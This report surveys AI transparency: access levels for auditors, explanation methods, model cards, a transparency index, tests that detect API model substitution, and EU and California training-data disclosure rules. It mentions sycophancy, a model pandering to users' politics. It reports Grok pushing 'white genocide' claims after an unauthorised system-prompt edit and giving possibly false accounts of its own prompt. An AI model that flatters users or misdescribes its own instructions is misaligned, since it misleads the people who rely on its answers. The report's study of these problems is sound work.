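# What model disclosure and researcher access reveal about AI system decisions

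## What can be disclosed about an AI system, and what counts as explaining a decision

Banks, hospitals, employers and public agencies use AI systems to rank, approve and refuse, and much of the public now puts questions to chatbots. An applicant who is refused a loan wants to know why, and so does a regulator who notices that the bank refuses young people more often than their finances would suggest. The developer, the organisation that trained the model and controls it, holds most of the evidence. Outsiders can read what the developer publishes or run the tests it allows. For about a decade, computer scientists, lawyers and social scientists have studied how much either route can explain. The answer now matters legally in the European Union, where some people can demand an explanation of an automated decision about them.

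In this report, a "decision" is any output of an AI system that someone may need explained. Examples include a loan refusal, a chatbot's false statement about a living person, and a pattern that recurs across thousands of a chatbot's answers.

### From input to output

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, use the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and applies for a loan. An automated system refuses her. Suppose that the system is tiny. It multiplies her income in thousands by 0.02 and her balance in thousands by 0.1, adds the two products and subtracts 2.4:

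0.02 × 50 + 0.1 × 4 − 2.4 = 1.0 + 0.4 − 2.4 = −1.0

A standard formula, the logistic function, turns −1.0 into an estimated repayment probability of about 27%. The bank lends at 50% or above, so it does not lend to her.

The numbers 0.02, 0.1 and 2.4 are the model's weights. A training program, rather than anyone at the bank, adjusted them until the formula fitted the training data, the records of past borrowers, as well as it could. The intermediate numbers 1.0 and 0.4 are activations, and the raw score of −1.0 is a logit. Someone at the bank set the 50% threshold, which is not part of the model. With a threshold of 25%, she would have got the loan under the same model.

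A language model works in broadly the same way, with billions of weights instead of three. Software splits the text into words and pieces of words, and the model computes successive layers of activations from them. At the end it produces one logit for every possible next word. A formula then converts the logits into probabilities, and the software picks a word, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Some developers let outsiders see the logarithms of these probabilities, called log-probabilities. The input usually begins with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer or the product's operator places before every conversation, often out of the user's sight. Two products with identical weights can therefore answer the same question differently.

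### What may need explaining

A bank's refusal of one applicant is a single output. If the bank refuses applicants under 26 far more often than older people with the same finances, that pattern is visible only across many cases. Some decisions are better described as lasting tendencies. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) discusses sycophancy, a language model's tendency to pander to its user, for instance by answering differently once the user mentions being conservative or liberal.

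Researchers in explainable AI, the field that builds methods for explaining model outputs, commonly divide explanations into two kinds. *The Bidirectional Relationship Between XAI and Regulation* (2025) gives the usual terms: local explanations cover a particular input and output, and global explanations cover the model's overall behaviour. Patterns and tendencies both count as global, but they require different evidence. A pattern is a fact about a set of cases, which someone with the files can count. Claiming a tendency means predicting how the model will respond in untried cases, which counting alone cannot fully establish.

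For any of these, one can ask what the system did, what inside it produced that behavior, and how its development led it to work that way. For the age pattern, a table of refusal rates answers the first question. The answer to the second might be a weight on age itself, or on something that goes with age, such as how long a person has held an account. The answer to the third might be old lending records from years when the bank rarely lent to young people. Answering one question does not answer the others. The bank could measure the refusal rates exactly and still not know which of the system's inputs produces the pattern.

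Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* that three research communities have formed around roughly these questions. Feature attribution scores the parts of an input by their influence on the output, component attribution scores the parts of the model, and data attribution scores the training examples. The three communities share most of their techniques. The simplest is to blank out part of the input, disturb a component, or delete a training example and retrain the model, and then see what changes.

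Measuring the influence of training examples takes far more computation than measuring the influence of input features. Removing input features one at a time takes about one model run per feature, while removing training examples one at a time requires a complete retraining for each. Fully accounting for how the examples act in combination would require retraining the model on every possible subset, or 2ⁿ times for n examples. Both kinds of retraining are impractical for a large language model, so researchers use approximations.

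### Disclosure and access

A developer can give outsiders several kinds of information and access. Model metadata is the easiest to publish, and includes the version, size, computing power used in training, system prompt, evaluation results and permitted uses. The developer can also name its data sources, summarise them or share the full data. It can offer an API, an interface through which others send inputs and receive outputs while the weights stay on the developer's servers. It can expose internal features, which are directions or patterns in the activations that tend to correspond to a recognisable concept, such as the user's politics. It can release the weights, which lets anyone with a copy run and alter the model. It can also share internal records, such as training logs, unpublished test results and the documents behind a decision to launch.

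Disclosure is what a developer publishes about its system, and readers must trust it unless they can check it. Access lets outsiders run tests on the model, or inspect it and the records of how it was made. For example, a developer might disclose that its loan model treats men and women alike. An outsider with access could check this claim by sending the model ten thousand pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex. If the developer publishes the model's weights, outsiders can run any test they have the skill and computers for.

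Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that disclosure alone cannot earn well-founded trust in the most capable systems. They write that published information rarely gives the exact conditions of an evaluation or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Much of what companies leave unpublished is legitimately confidential. They therefore grade audits by how much the auditor has to take on the company's word. At the top of their scale, an auditor could rule out material deception by the company, but they judged this not yet feasible in January 2026. Even the weakest form of access, which only lets a tester send queries, helps somewhat because it provides concrete evidence about the particular system under audit, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

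Casper and colleagues sort access into the kinds in the table below and argue that a rigorous audit needs more than outputs. The table only matches each kind of access to the questions it could answer in principle. Gradients, in the third row, measure how a small change in a weight or an input would shift the output. Fine-tuning is further training on new examples.

| Access | What the outsider can reach | What did the system do? | What inside produced it? | Where in its making did it come from? |
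|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs of the tester's choice, and the outputs | Yes, for the inputs tried | No, only guesses from behaviour | No |
| Grey-box | Some internals as well, such as log-probabilities or certain activations | Yes, and how close the call was | In part | No |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, and the ability to fine-tune | Yes, for the inputs tried | Yes, if the tools are good enough | Seldom, without the training data |
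| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, logs, internal test results, staff | Only what the records contain | No, though code shows the design | Yes, where the records are complete |

The rows are most useful in combination. For example, Zhang and colleagues describe a common family of methods that trace an output to particular training examples by comparing each example's gradient with the output's gradient. These methods require both the weights and the training data.

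Writers define grey-box and white-box access differently. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts fine-tuning on custom data as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues count it as white-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that deploys someone else's model, which has the logs, the system prompt and the records of the model's actions but none of its internals. The same paper counts training data as part of white-box access. A report that an auditor had "grey-box access" therefore means little without a list of what the auditor could access.

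Even the deepest access to a model does not reveal everything about its behaviour. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that developers' own teams have the deepest access, while users and outside researchers often encounter behaviour that did not appear in controlled tests.

### Why seeing a component is not understanding a decision

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) draws on earlier critiques of transparency to argue that openness alone is not enough to understand and govern algorithms. It traces the ideal of transparency back to the Enlightenment and lists ten limits to it. The ideal assumes that observing a system gives insight, and that insight gives the knowledge needed to govern it. Ananny and Crawford deny that these steps hold. An organisation can release so much material that the important part gets lost. The code and data of a system that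 keeps changing show only its state at one moment. People who see everything may still not understand it. When Google's photo application labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015, the engineers had complete access to the design but could not say precisely where the fault was.

That last example is slightly dated, because researchers have better tools for examining activations than they had in 2015. This limit is therefore partly technical and may shrink. Another part of the argument does not depend on tools. Ananny and Crawford hold that an algorithmic system is made up of code, data, people and institutional habits, and that anyone who wants to make it accountable has to examine the whole system as well as the inside of any one part.

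Anyone who has the toy loan model's three weights can recompute the refusal exactly. They still cannot tell why a dollar in the account counts five times as much as a dollar of income, because the reason lies in the records of past borrowers, or why the bank chose a threshold of 50%.

Günther and colleagues add that an explanation can be correct and still mislead. In their example, the bank tells the applicant that her balance is too low and suggests raising it to $14,000. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a similar case that would have had a different outcome. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. With the toy formula the plan works, since 1.1 + 1.4 − 2.4 is just above zero. But if the bank uses a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, the border between approval and refusal can be so irregular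 that she is refused again for saving more than the suggested sum or being two years older. The bank's statement was true of the exact case it described but told her nothing reliable about similar cases, and she has no way of knowing which kind of model the bank uses.

Specialists can fall into the same trap. A popular method called SHAP splits a model's output into one contribution per input feature, plus the model's average output:

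f(x) = Φ₁(x) + … + Φ_d(x) + E[f(X)]

Here f(x) is the output for one person, each Φ is the contribution of one of that person's d features, and the last term is the average. Günther and colleagues imagine a doctor who uses such a model to predict heart disease and looks at a plot of the contribution of age across similar patients. The contribution rises with age, so the doctor concludes that the model would rate this patient a higher risk if he were older. But in one of their cases, the predicted risk falls as age increases and everything else stays fixed. The contributions of the other features can also change with age, and the plot for age does not show them.

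Günther and colleagues' remedy is an "explanation card" that states how far an explanation can be relied on. One sample card, for a decision tree trained on German credit data, advises an applicant to build up savings of 100 marks. According to the card, this advice holds only as long as the applicant does not open a checking account, and changing jobs may alter the result. The card improves on a counterfactual alone, at least in principle, but Günther and colleagues leave tests with actual users to future work. Only the provider can see the model's decision boundary, so the provider has to compute the card, which becomes another disclosure the applicant must take on trust.

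### Who is asking

*Transparent to whom?*, a paper from the same year as Ananny and Crawford's, concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience for what is disclosed. Audiences differ in what they want from disclosure.

An affected person mostly needs to understand one output well enough to contest it or to do better next time. In the leading European case, an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria had scored the customer's credit automatically. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different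 data would have changed the result might. The court thus comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, which have the weakness that Günther and colleagues found.

For certain high-risk uses, the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, where other EU law does not already provide such a right. The deployer, here the bank, must give the explanation, though it may have bought the model from someone else and know little about it. The Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to give deployers what they need to interpret the outputs. But a July 2026 amendment, set out in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, postponed the high-risk obligations for the Act's listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

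Researchers tend to ask about patterns, and the access they need depends on the question. The US telecommunications agency NTIA says in *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024) that access to inputs and outputs may be enough to find out whether an application discriminates unlawfully, while studying the damage a malicious user could do with an advanced model may require far more.

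To establish whether a company has followed the rules, a regulator wants formal records that will hold up in a dispute. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) notes that this formality can conflict with the simplicity users want. Regulators can also see information that others cannot. In the Austrian case, a firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may have. Since July 2026, the AI Office, the EU body that supervises general-purpose models, has had the power to demand information from their developers and to run its own evaluations.

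Rights holders, such as novelists and photographers, want to know whether their work is in the training data, and may not care about any particular output. A searchable list of sources would serve them better than the weights. Some respondents to NTIA's consultation asked that creators and private individuals have the right to request access to datasets and report copyrighted works or personal data. NTIA warned that opening data for inspection can expose the people whose details are in it.

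## Reading model documentation and checking it against the running system

Most attempts to explain a model's behaviour start with the developer's published documentation. For a language model this is usually a model card, a short description of one model in a fairly standard format, or a system card, a longer report that also covers safety tests and safeguards. Both describe the model at release, but the system a user encounters months later may be different. A researcher therefore has to check which claims the document supports and whether it describes the system that gave the answer.

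### What the fields of a card support

Suppose a hospital's chatbot refuses to tell a nurse the maximum dose of a common painkiller. She wants to know why, and she finds the model card for the underlying model.

With the name, version and release date, she or a researcher helping her can put the same question to the same model. Without them, the other fields are hard to use. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) compared what thirteen developers publish about their main models. All thirteen keep a public change log, but six, including Amazon, Meta and xAI, disclose no protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

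A model's size and training compute explain almost nothing about why it refused a particular request. Meta reported that pre-training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours on H100 chips, which is useful for estimating costs or emissions. Researchers can also use an open-weight model's size to judge whether they could run their own copy, which some of the tests described below require.

Evaluation results let readers compare models on the questions in the test. IBM, for example, gives its Granite model a score of 0.85 for avoiding discrimination, on a scale where higher is better. The score does not show which questions the model did badly on, and the test questions may be quite unlike a hospital's. Wan and colleagues also reproduce scores labelled Granite 3.0, but they assessed Granite 3.3, so even a careful reader could attribute the scores to the wrong version. Twelve of the thirteen developers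 published capability results, but only two released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. None reported how far the training data overlapped with the test questions, so a high score on a medical exam may partly reflect questions the model had already seen.

Nine developers list the risks they considered, and four published risk test results at release. If the developer notes in the model card that the model refuses too many medical questions, the nurse knows that her case is a familiar type, but not what caused it. She learns very little if the card leaves the problem out, because the developer may never have checked for it.

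The developer's policy on model behaviour is often more useful for explaining a refusal. In its technical report for Llama 2, Meta listed unqualified medical advice among the risks it considered, so a reader could infer that some refusals of medical questions were deliberate. Meta published nothing similar for Llama 4, so the same refusal by the newer model could come from a policy, a side effect of training or the hospital's own instructions.

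The system prompt could confirm or rule out that last possibility. If the hospital's supplier told the chatbot never to discuss doses, that one line probably explains the refusal. But a developer that publishes a system prompt normally publishes the default for its own product, and the supplier probably wrote a different one.

All thirteen developers also publish permitted and prohibited uses. These matter for deciding who is responsible if the chatbot gets a dose wrong, but they do not explain why it gave that dose. The hospital may also learn from them that it is using the model in a way the developer did not plan for.

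### Grok's system prompt in May 2025

In May 2025, a system-prompt change apparently did explain strange behaviour by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok told users of the social network X about a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa. The remarks were unrelated to the users' questions and stopped after a few hours, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation in the early hours of 14 May, as The Decoder reported in *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). The change bypassed the company's review process. xAI promised stricter checks and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and said it would publish its prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

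The explanation fits the behaviour well because a system prompt is sent with every question, whatever its topic. An operator can also change a prompt in minutes, while retraining a model takes much longer.

xAI's explanation is plausible, but outsiders have to rely on the company's word that it is correct. xAI disclosed neither how the model had been changed nor who changed it, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*. Grok's replies to users included the claim that its prompt had instructed it to treat the white genocide story as real and to bring it up even when the question was unrelated. This claim matches Grok's behavior, but language models often produce false accounts of this kind. The prompts that xAI published contain mostly technical instructions, as heise online notes.

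Publishing the prompts still helps with later cases, because anyone can compare Grok's behaviour before and after a published edit, provided the published text is the one running. When Grok questioned the Holocaust death toll around the same time, xAI did not clarify whether the altered prompt was responsible. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) reports three incidents in 2025 in which a modified prompt reached Grok's users on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a faulty update.

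### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The index by Wan and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford, measures what AI developers disclose. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each: 34 on the resources used to build a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself, and 36 on its use and effects. For the 2025 edition, the team contacted 23 companies. Seven wrote their own reports against the indicators, and the team compiled reports on six others from public sources, with help from an AI agent. Two people scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

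The third and apparently latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index came out in 2025. Companies scored just under 41 out of 100 on average, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) gives the 2025 average as 40. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney each scored 14.

The industry is most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how that use affects society. On average, companies earned 15% of the points for the properties of their data, such as its size and the languages in it. They earned 26% for compute, 25% for usage data and 29% for impact. Six companies, including Google and OpenAI, earned nothing for basic information about the model, such as its size and architecture. A company can publish its model's weights and still be secretive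 about the rest. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all released theirs and scored 32, 31 and 26.

The fall from 58 to 40 exaggerates the decline. The team kept only 9 of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several others stricter. The set of companies also changed, and the four that entered in 2025 average 21.5. For the nine companies scored in both years, the published figures imply an average drop of only five or six points. Some individual scores changed much more. Mistral fell by 37 points and Meta by 29, while IBM gained 31. Some of the losses came from companies withholding information they had previously disclosed, such as the name of OpenAI's computing provider, which OpenAI gave in 2024 but not in 2025.

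Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) measures disclosure, and only indirectly whether a disclosure is useful. Disclosing water consumption counts as much as disclosing the system prompt. A company can earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the firm that holds it. The index's team has tried to make it harder to earn points with empty statements. Under the old rules, a developer could score by describing its model as capable of "text generation", but now it must list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A company's total also partly reflects its willingness to take part. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as the others, although they may also have been more open to begin with. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

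Individual indicators are much more useful than the total score for explaining a particular decision. xAI's 14 points include three of the four for model behaviour, the group that covers the system prompt. Those disclosures would have helped a user puzzled by Grok in May 2025 more than a full account of xAI's energy use.

### What the law requires developers to publish

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), signed in September 2025, requires some of this documentation. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must publish a transparency report when they release a new model or substantially modify an old one. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, any general restrictions on use and a way to contact the developer. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also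 summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments and the results, and say how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card containing this information meets the requirement. The law does not require the report to include the system prompt, so a compliant report might not have helped people understand Grok's behavior.

Developers can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Most of the documentation it calls for goes to the AI Office and to companies that build on the model, and signatories are only "encouraged to consider" publishing it. Signatories with the most capable models also commit to publishing summaries of their safety frameworks and risk reports where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The Act itself requires a public summary of training data. When Wan and colleagues finished the index, seven of the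 thirteen companies it covered had signed the whole code and xAI had signed part of it. The researchers expected the data summary to raise scores in later editions, but thought the code had come too late to affect the 2025 results.

### Comparing the running model with a reference copy

Even an accurate model card is of little use if the provider is running a different model. Many companies sell access to models that someone else developed, and they can save money by compressing the weights or answering some requests with a cheaper model. Comparing single answers does not reveal these changes, because the software picks words partly at random.

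Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole distributions of answers instead. The researcher sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a reference copy, which runs on the developer's published weights with the same settings. The test then measures the distance between the two sets of answers with a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD = average k(reference, reference) + average k(API, API) − 2 × average k(reference, API)

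Here k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same word or character. If both sets come from the same model, answers match as often across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero.

For example, a reference copy might answer a prompt with a single word, "yes" or "no", and return "yes" half of the time, while the API returns "yes" nine times out of ten. Two reference answers agree with probability 0.5, two API answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, and a reference answer and an API answer agree with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

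Small samples differ somewhat by chance, so the researcher needs to know how large an MMD chance could produce. One way is to pool all the answers, split them at random into two groups, recompute the MMD, and repeat this about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of random splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original. If it is below a level chosen in advance, such as 1%, the researcher concludes that the distributions differ.

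In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test had a median power (the chance of catching a real difference) of 77.4% against compressed weights and watermarks, which are hidden statistical marks in the text. It was much weaker at detecting weights that had only been rounded to 16 bits. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular company, for four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted either full or 16-bit precision as honest, and 11 endpoints still failed. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's version of one Llama model differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different company's model, did. A failed test does not identify the cause, which may be compression, a wrong setting or a different model.

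### Where substitution tests fail

Later work is less encouraging, especially about providers who try to hide a substitution. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found that the MMD test caught compressed versions of smaller models less than 20% of the time. For larger models, it did no better than chance when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the compressed version. Classifiers trained to recognise a model's style were right about half the time, also no better than chance. Asking the model what it is failed too, because models rarely state their own size correctly and a system prompt can make them give a false name. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

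Honest providers choose their own randomness settings, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, usually without documenting them. These choices change the output, so a test that compares an API with a single reference setup may wrongly flag an honest provider. *API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, recalibrated earlier tests to accept the usual range of honest settings. After recalibration, neither the MMD test nor the rank-based uniformity test had any power, with 200 requests, to detect a provider that replaced 10% of answers. The rank-based test checks where the API's answers fall in a reference model's own ranking, as *DiFR* (2025) explains.

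API-TAIL's alternative is to look for individual answers that the advertised model would be unlikely to write. The auditor runs a copy of that model and computes how surprising it finds each word, measured as the negative logarithm of the word's probability. Each answer then gets a score:

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

An honest provider's settings tend to shift the scores of all the answers together. The method therefore first adjusts the assumed randomness setting until the scores centre on zero, then counts the answers that still score above 3. Too many of these suggests that a second model wrote some of the answers. With 200 requests and 10% of answers replaced, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. The false-alarm rate stayed below 7% for each of 26 endpoints classed as honest. But in one setting the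 method never detected the previous release of the same model, and even with a quarter of the answers replaced, it did so only 7% of the time. This is a serious gap, since an older release is a natural substitute. The auditor also needs the advertised model's weights, which rules out most leading commercial models.

For closed models, the best available reference is the developer's own API. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, used it to check "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini where the official service is expensive or unavailable. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services. They then tested 24 endpoints from three of the services by comparing their answers to specially designed questions with those expected from known models. Eleven endpoints failed this check. On a set of medical exam questions,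 Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. A researcher who used one of these services might therefore have attributed errors to a model that did not produce them. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence on model identity is probabilistic, and they do not extend it to the 14 services they did not test.

### Watching for changes over time

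A model can also change after a researcher has started studying it. Log-probabilities make this cheap to detect where the API provides them, because they show small shifts that may leave the chosen word unchanged. Chauvin and colleagues send a prompt consisting of the letter "x", request one word-piece in reply and record the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These vary a little even when nothing has changed, since servers handle requests in different batches and on different chips. The method therefore averages each candidate's log-probability over several requests and compares two periods:

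S = average over candidates of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

Random reshuffling again shows how large S could be by chance. Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on five small open models after altering them slightly, for instance by training them further on a handful of examples. It achieved an AUROC of 0.915 (0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect), against 0.670 for the MMD test. Checking one endpoint hourly would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for the MMD test.

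They then monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. Nobody outside the providers can confirm these changes. Two of the companies they asked did not reply, and two declined to give details. The method cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. It also needs log-probabilities, which only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) tries to avoid this limit by using only the first word-piece of the reply itself. Either method might miss a repeat of the Grok incident, because the altered prompt was in the version on X, and someone monitoring xAI's API would have been testing a different product.

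The usual precaution is to pin the version, which means requesting a dated snapshot instead of a general name that the provider can point to a newer model. How well this works seems to depend on the provider. Chauvin and colleagues detected no changes in OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which included a dated snapshot of GPT-4o, but they detected nine changes across 14 endpoints at Fireworks, which hosts open models. Of the 37 suspected changes in their study, 34 affected open-weight models. Anyone can download those weights and keep them unchanged, but people who use the model through an API can't be sure it stays the same. Researchers can partly protect themselves by saving repeated answers to a fixed set of prompts on the first day and using them as the reference in a later MMD test, even for a closed model.

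Stronger proof requires the provider's cooperation. Some recent chips include a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that can certify which code and weights it is running. Cai and colleagues found that such a system lost less than 3% of its total output when handling 64 requests at once, so speed is not the main obstacle. Providers have to choose to offer the certificates, and users have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

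## Reading published summaries of training data

Once researchers know which model gave an answer, they can look at the data that shaped it. Developers rarely say much about this data, and Wan and colleagues found that it is among the topics companies are most secretive about. The EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013 now require developers to publish a summary of it. A large language model's training data can run to trillions of words, so a summary has to omit nearly all of it. What a reader can learn depends largely on what each law lets the developer leave out.

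### The EU template

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, including free and open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. They must use the three-section template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (July 2025).

The first section identifies the developer and the model and describes the data in general terms, including its types, its languages and the date of the latest material. The developer reports the data's size by ticking one of three bands. For text, the bands are under 1 billion tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model processes), 1 billion to 10 trillion, and more than 10 trillion. For images, the dividing lines are 1 million and 1 billion images, and for audio and video they are 10,000 and 1 million hours. The largest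 dataset in the middle band for text could be ten thousand times the size of the smallest. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the think tank Open Future, criticises the Commission for accepting such broad ranges instead of precise figures.

The second section lists the sources, and the required detail varies with the type of source.

| Source | What the developer must publish | What it may leave out |
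|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, and a general description of the rest | Names of smaller datasets |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether it has such licences, and for what type of data | Who licensed what |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the rest | All other names |
| Pages the developer scraped | Names and behaviour of its crawlers (programs that collect web pages), dates, a description of the content, and the top 10% of domains | The other domains, and individual pages |
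| User data | Whether it trained on conversations or on data from its other services, and which services | How much it used |
| Synthetic data, meaning the output of AI models | Which models produced it | How much it used |
| Anything else, such as human feedback | A description in words | Amounts and individual items |

A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type that the developer used. If a developer used 5 trillion tokens of public text, the cut-off is 150 billion tokens, so a collection of 100 billion, roughly the length of several hundred thousand novels, could stay unnamed.

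For scraped pages, the developer lists the top 10% of domains (such as example.com), ranked by how much content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. An illustrator's personal website probably won't appear on either list. The lists also omit sites whose pages the developer got through Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, because the template treats such archives as public datasets. The Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular domain, but developers can decline.

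In the third section, the developer describes how it removed illegal material and how it respected opt-outs, the signals website owners use to refuse to let others mine their content.

The template does not require the exact mixture of sources, which could matter a great deal to someone studying bias. It also leaves out documents that a model looks up while answering, although the Commission acknowledges that they may significantly affect outputs. If the hospital chatbot from the previous section took a dose from the hospital's own guidelines, those guidelines would not appear in the summary.

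Developers have had to publish training data summaries for new models since 2 August 2025, and they have until 2 August 2027 for older ones. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce this duty with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal information requests to model developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic that became public in October covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

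The AI Office checks whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether a particular book or photograph was in the data. A rights holder who sues must still prove that the developer used the work, as the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance* points out.

### California's AB 2013 and xAI's challenge

The Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers generative AI systems that Californians can use, including free ones and those released as far back as 2022. Developers must post a "high-level summary" on their websites. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, sets out its twelve topics. Developers must describe:

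- the sources or owners of the datasets;
- what the data does for the system;
- the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates may suffice;
- the kinds of data points;
- whether the data includes material under copyright or other intellectual property rights, or is entirely in the public domain;
- whether the developer bought or licensed the data;
- whether it includes personal information;
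- whether it includes aggregate consumer information;
- whether and why the developer cleaned or processed it;
- when the developer collected it, and whether collection continues;
- when the developer first used it;
- whether the developer used synthetic data.

Some of these topics go beyond the EU template, particularly the purpose of the data and the reasons for cleaning it. But California does not expressly require a list of scraped domains or individual works. The law also sets no penalty of its own. In its analysis, a legislative committee expected the state to enforce it through general rules on unfair competition. OpenAI's Californian disclosure covers its systems together and sorts the data into broad groups, such as public material and data from partners, though it does give 2018 as the approximate start of data collection.

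xAI wants the courts to strike the law down. xAI asked a federal court to stop California from enforcing it while the case continues. xAI argues that the state is compelling it to speak, which the First Amendment to the US Constitution restricts. It wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling purpose and a rule closely fitted to it. xAI also argues that the law is too vague to follow and that publishing its trade secrets would amount to an unconstitutional taking of property. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show rivals which data to collect.

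California replies that the summaries are factual statements about a product, so the law should face an easier test. It says they help people compare systems and work out where a system's biases might come from. On trade secrets, the state argues that the law asks only for high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish. The Knight First Amendment Institute supports the state on the speech question. In a brief described in its *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give the public accurate information about commercial products, and that this law does not appear to burden xAI's speech unduly.

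On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to temporarily block the law. He considered the disclosures likely to be commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, which heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyer where California's power to demand information would end. As of 28 November, the court had not ruled and the law remained in force. The appeal concerns only the temporary block, so the ruling will probably leave the constitutional questions unresolved.

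California's answer on trade secrets is plausible, but it has a drawback: the less detail the law requires, the less readers can learn from the summaries, even though trade secrets are safer. xAI's claim is also hard for outsiders to judge, because the company cannot describe the secret publicly without revealing it.

### How the published summaries score

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) turns the EU template into 242 metrics. Each is a question about the document, such as whether the developer gives its name or whether it gives contact details. An assessor scores each metric 1, 0.5 or 0 and multiplies the score by a weight for importance. Metrics for clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness count towards a summary's transparency. Those for accessibility and comprehension count towards its usefulness,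 meaning whether people can act on the information. Each summary gets a percentage and a letter grade for transparency and for usefulness.

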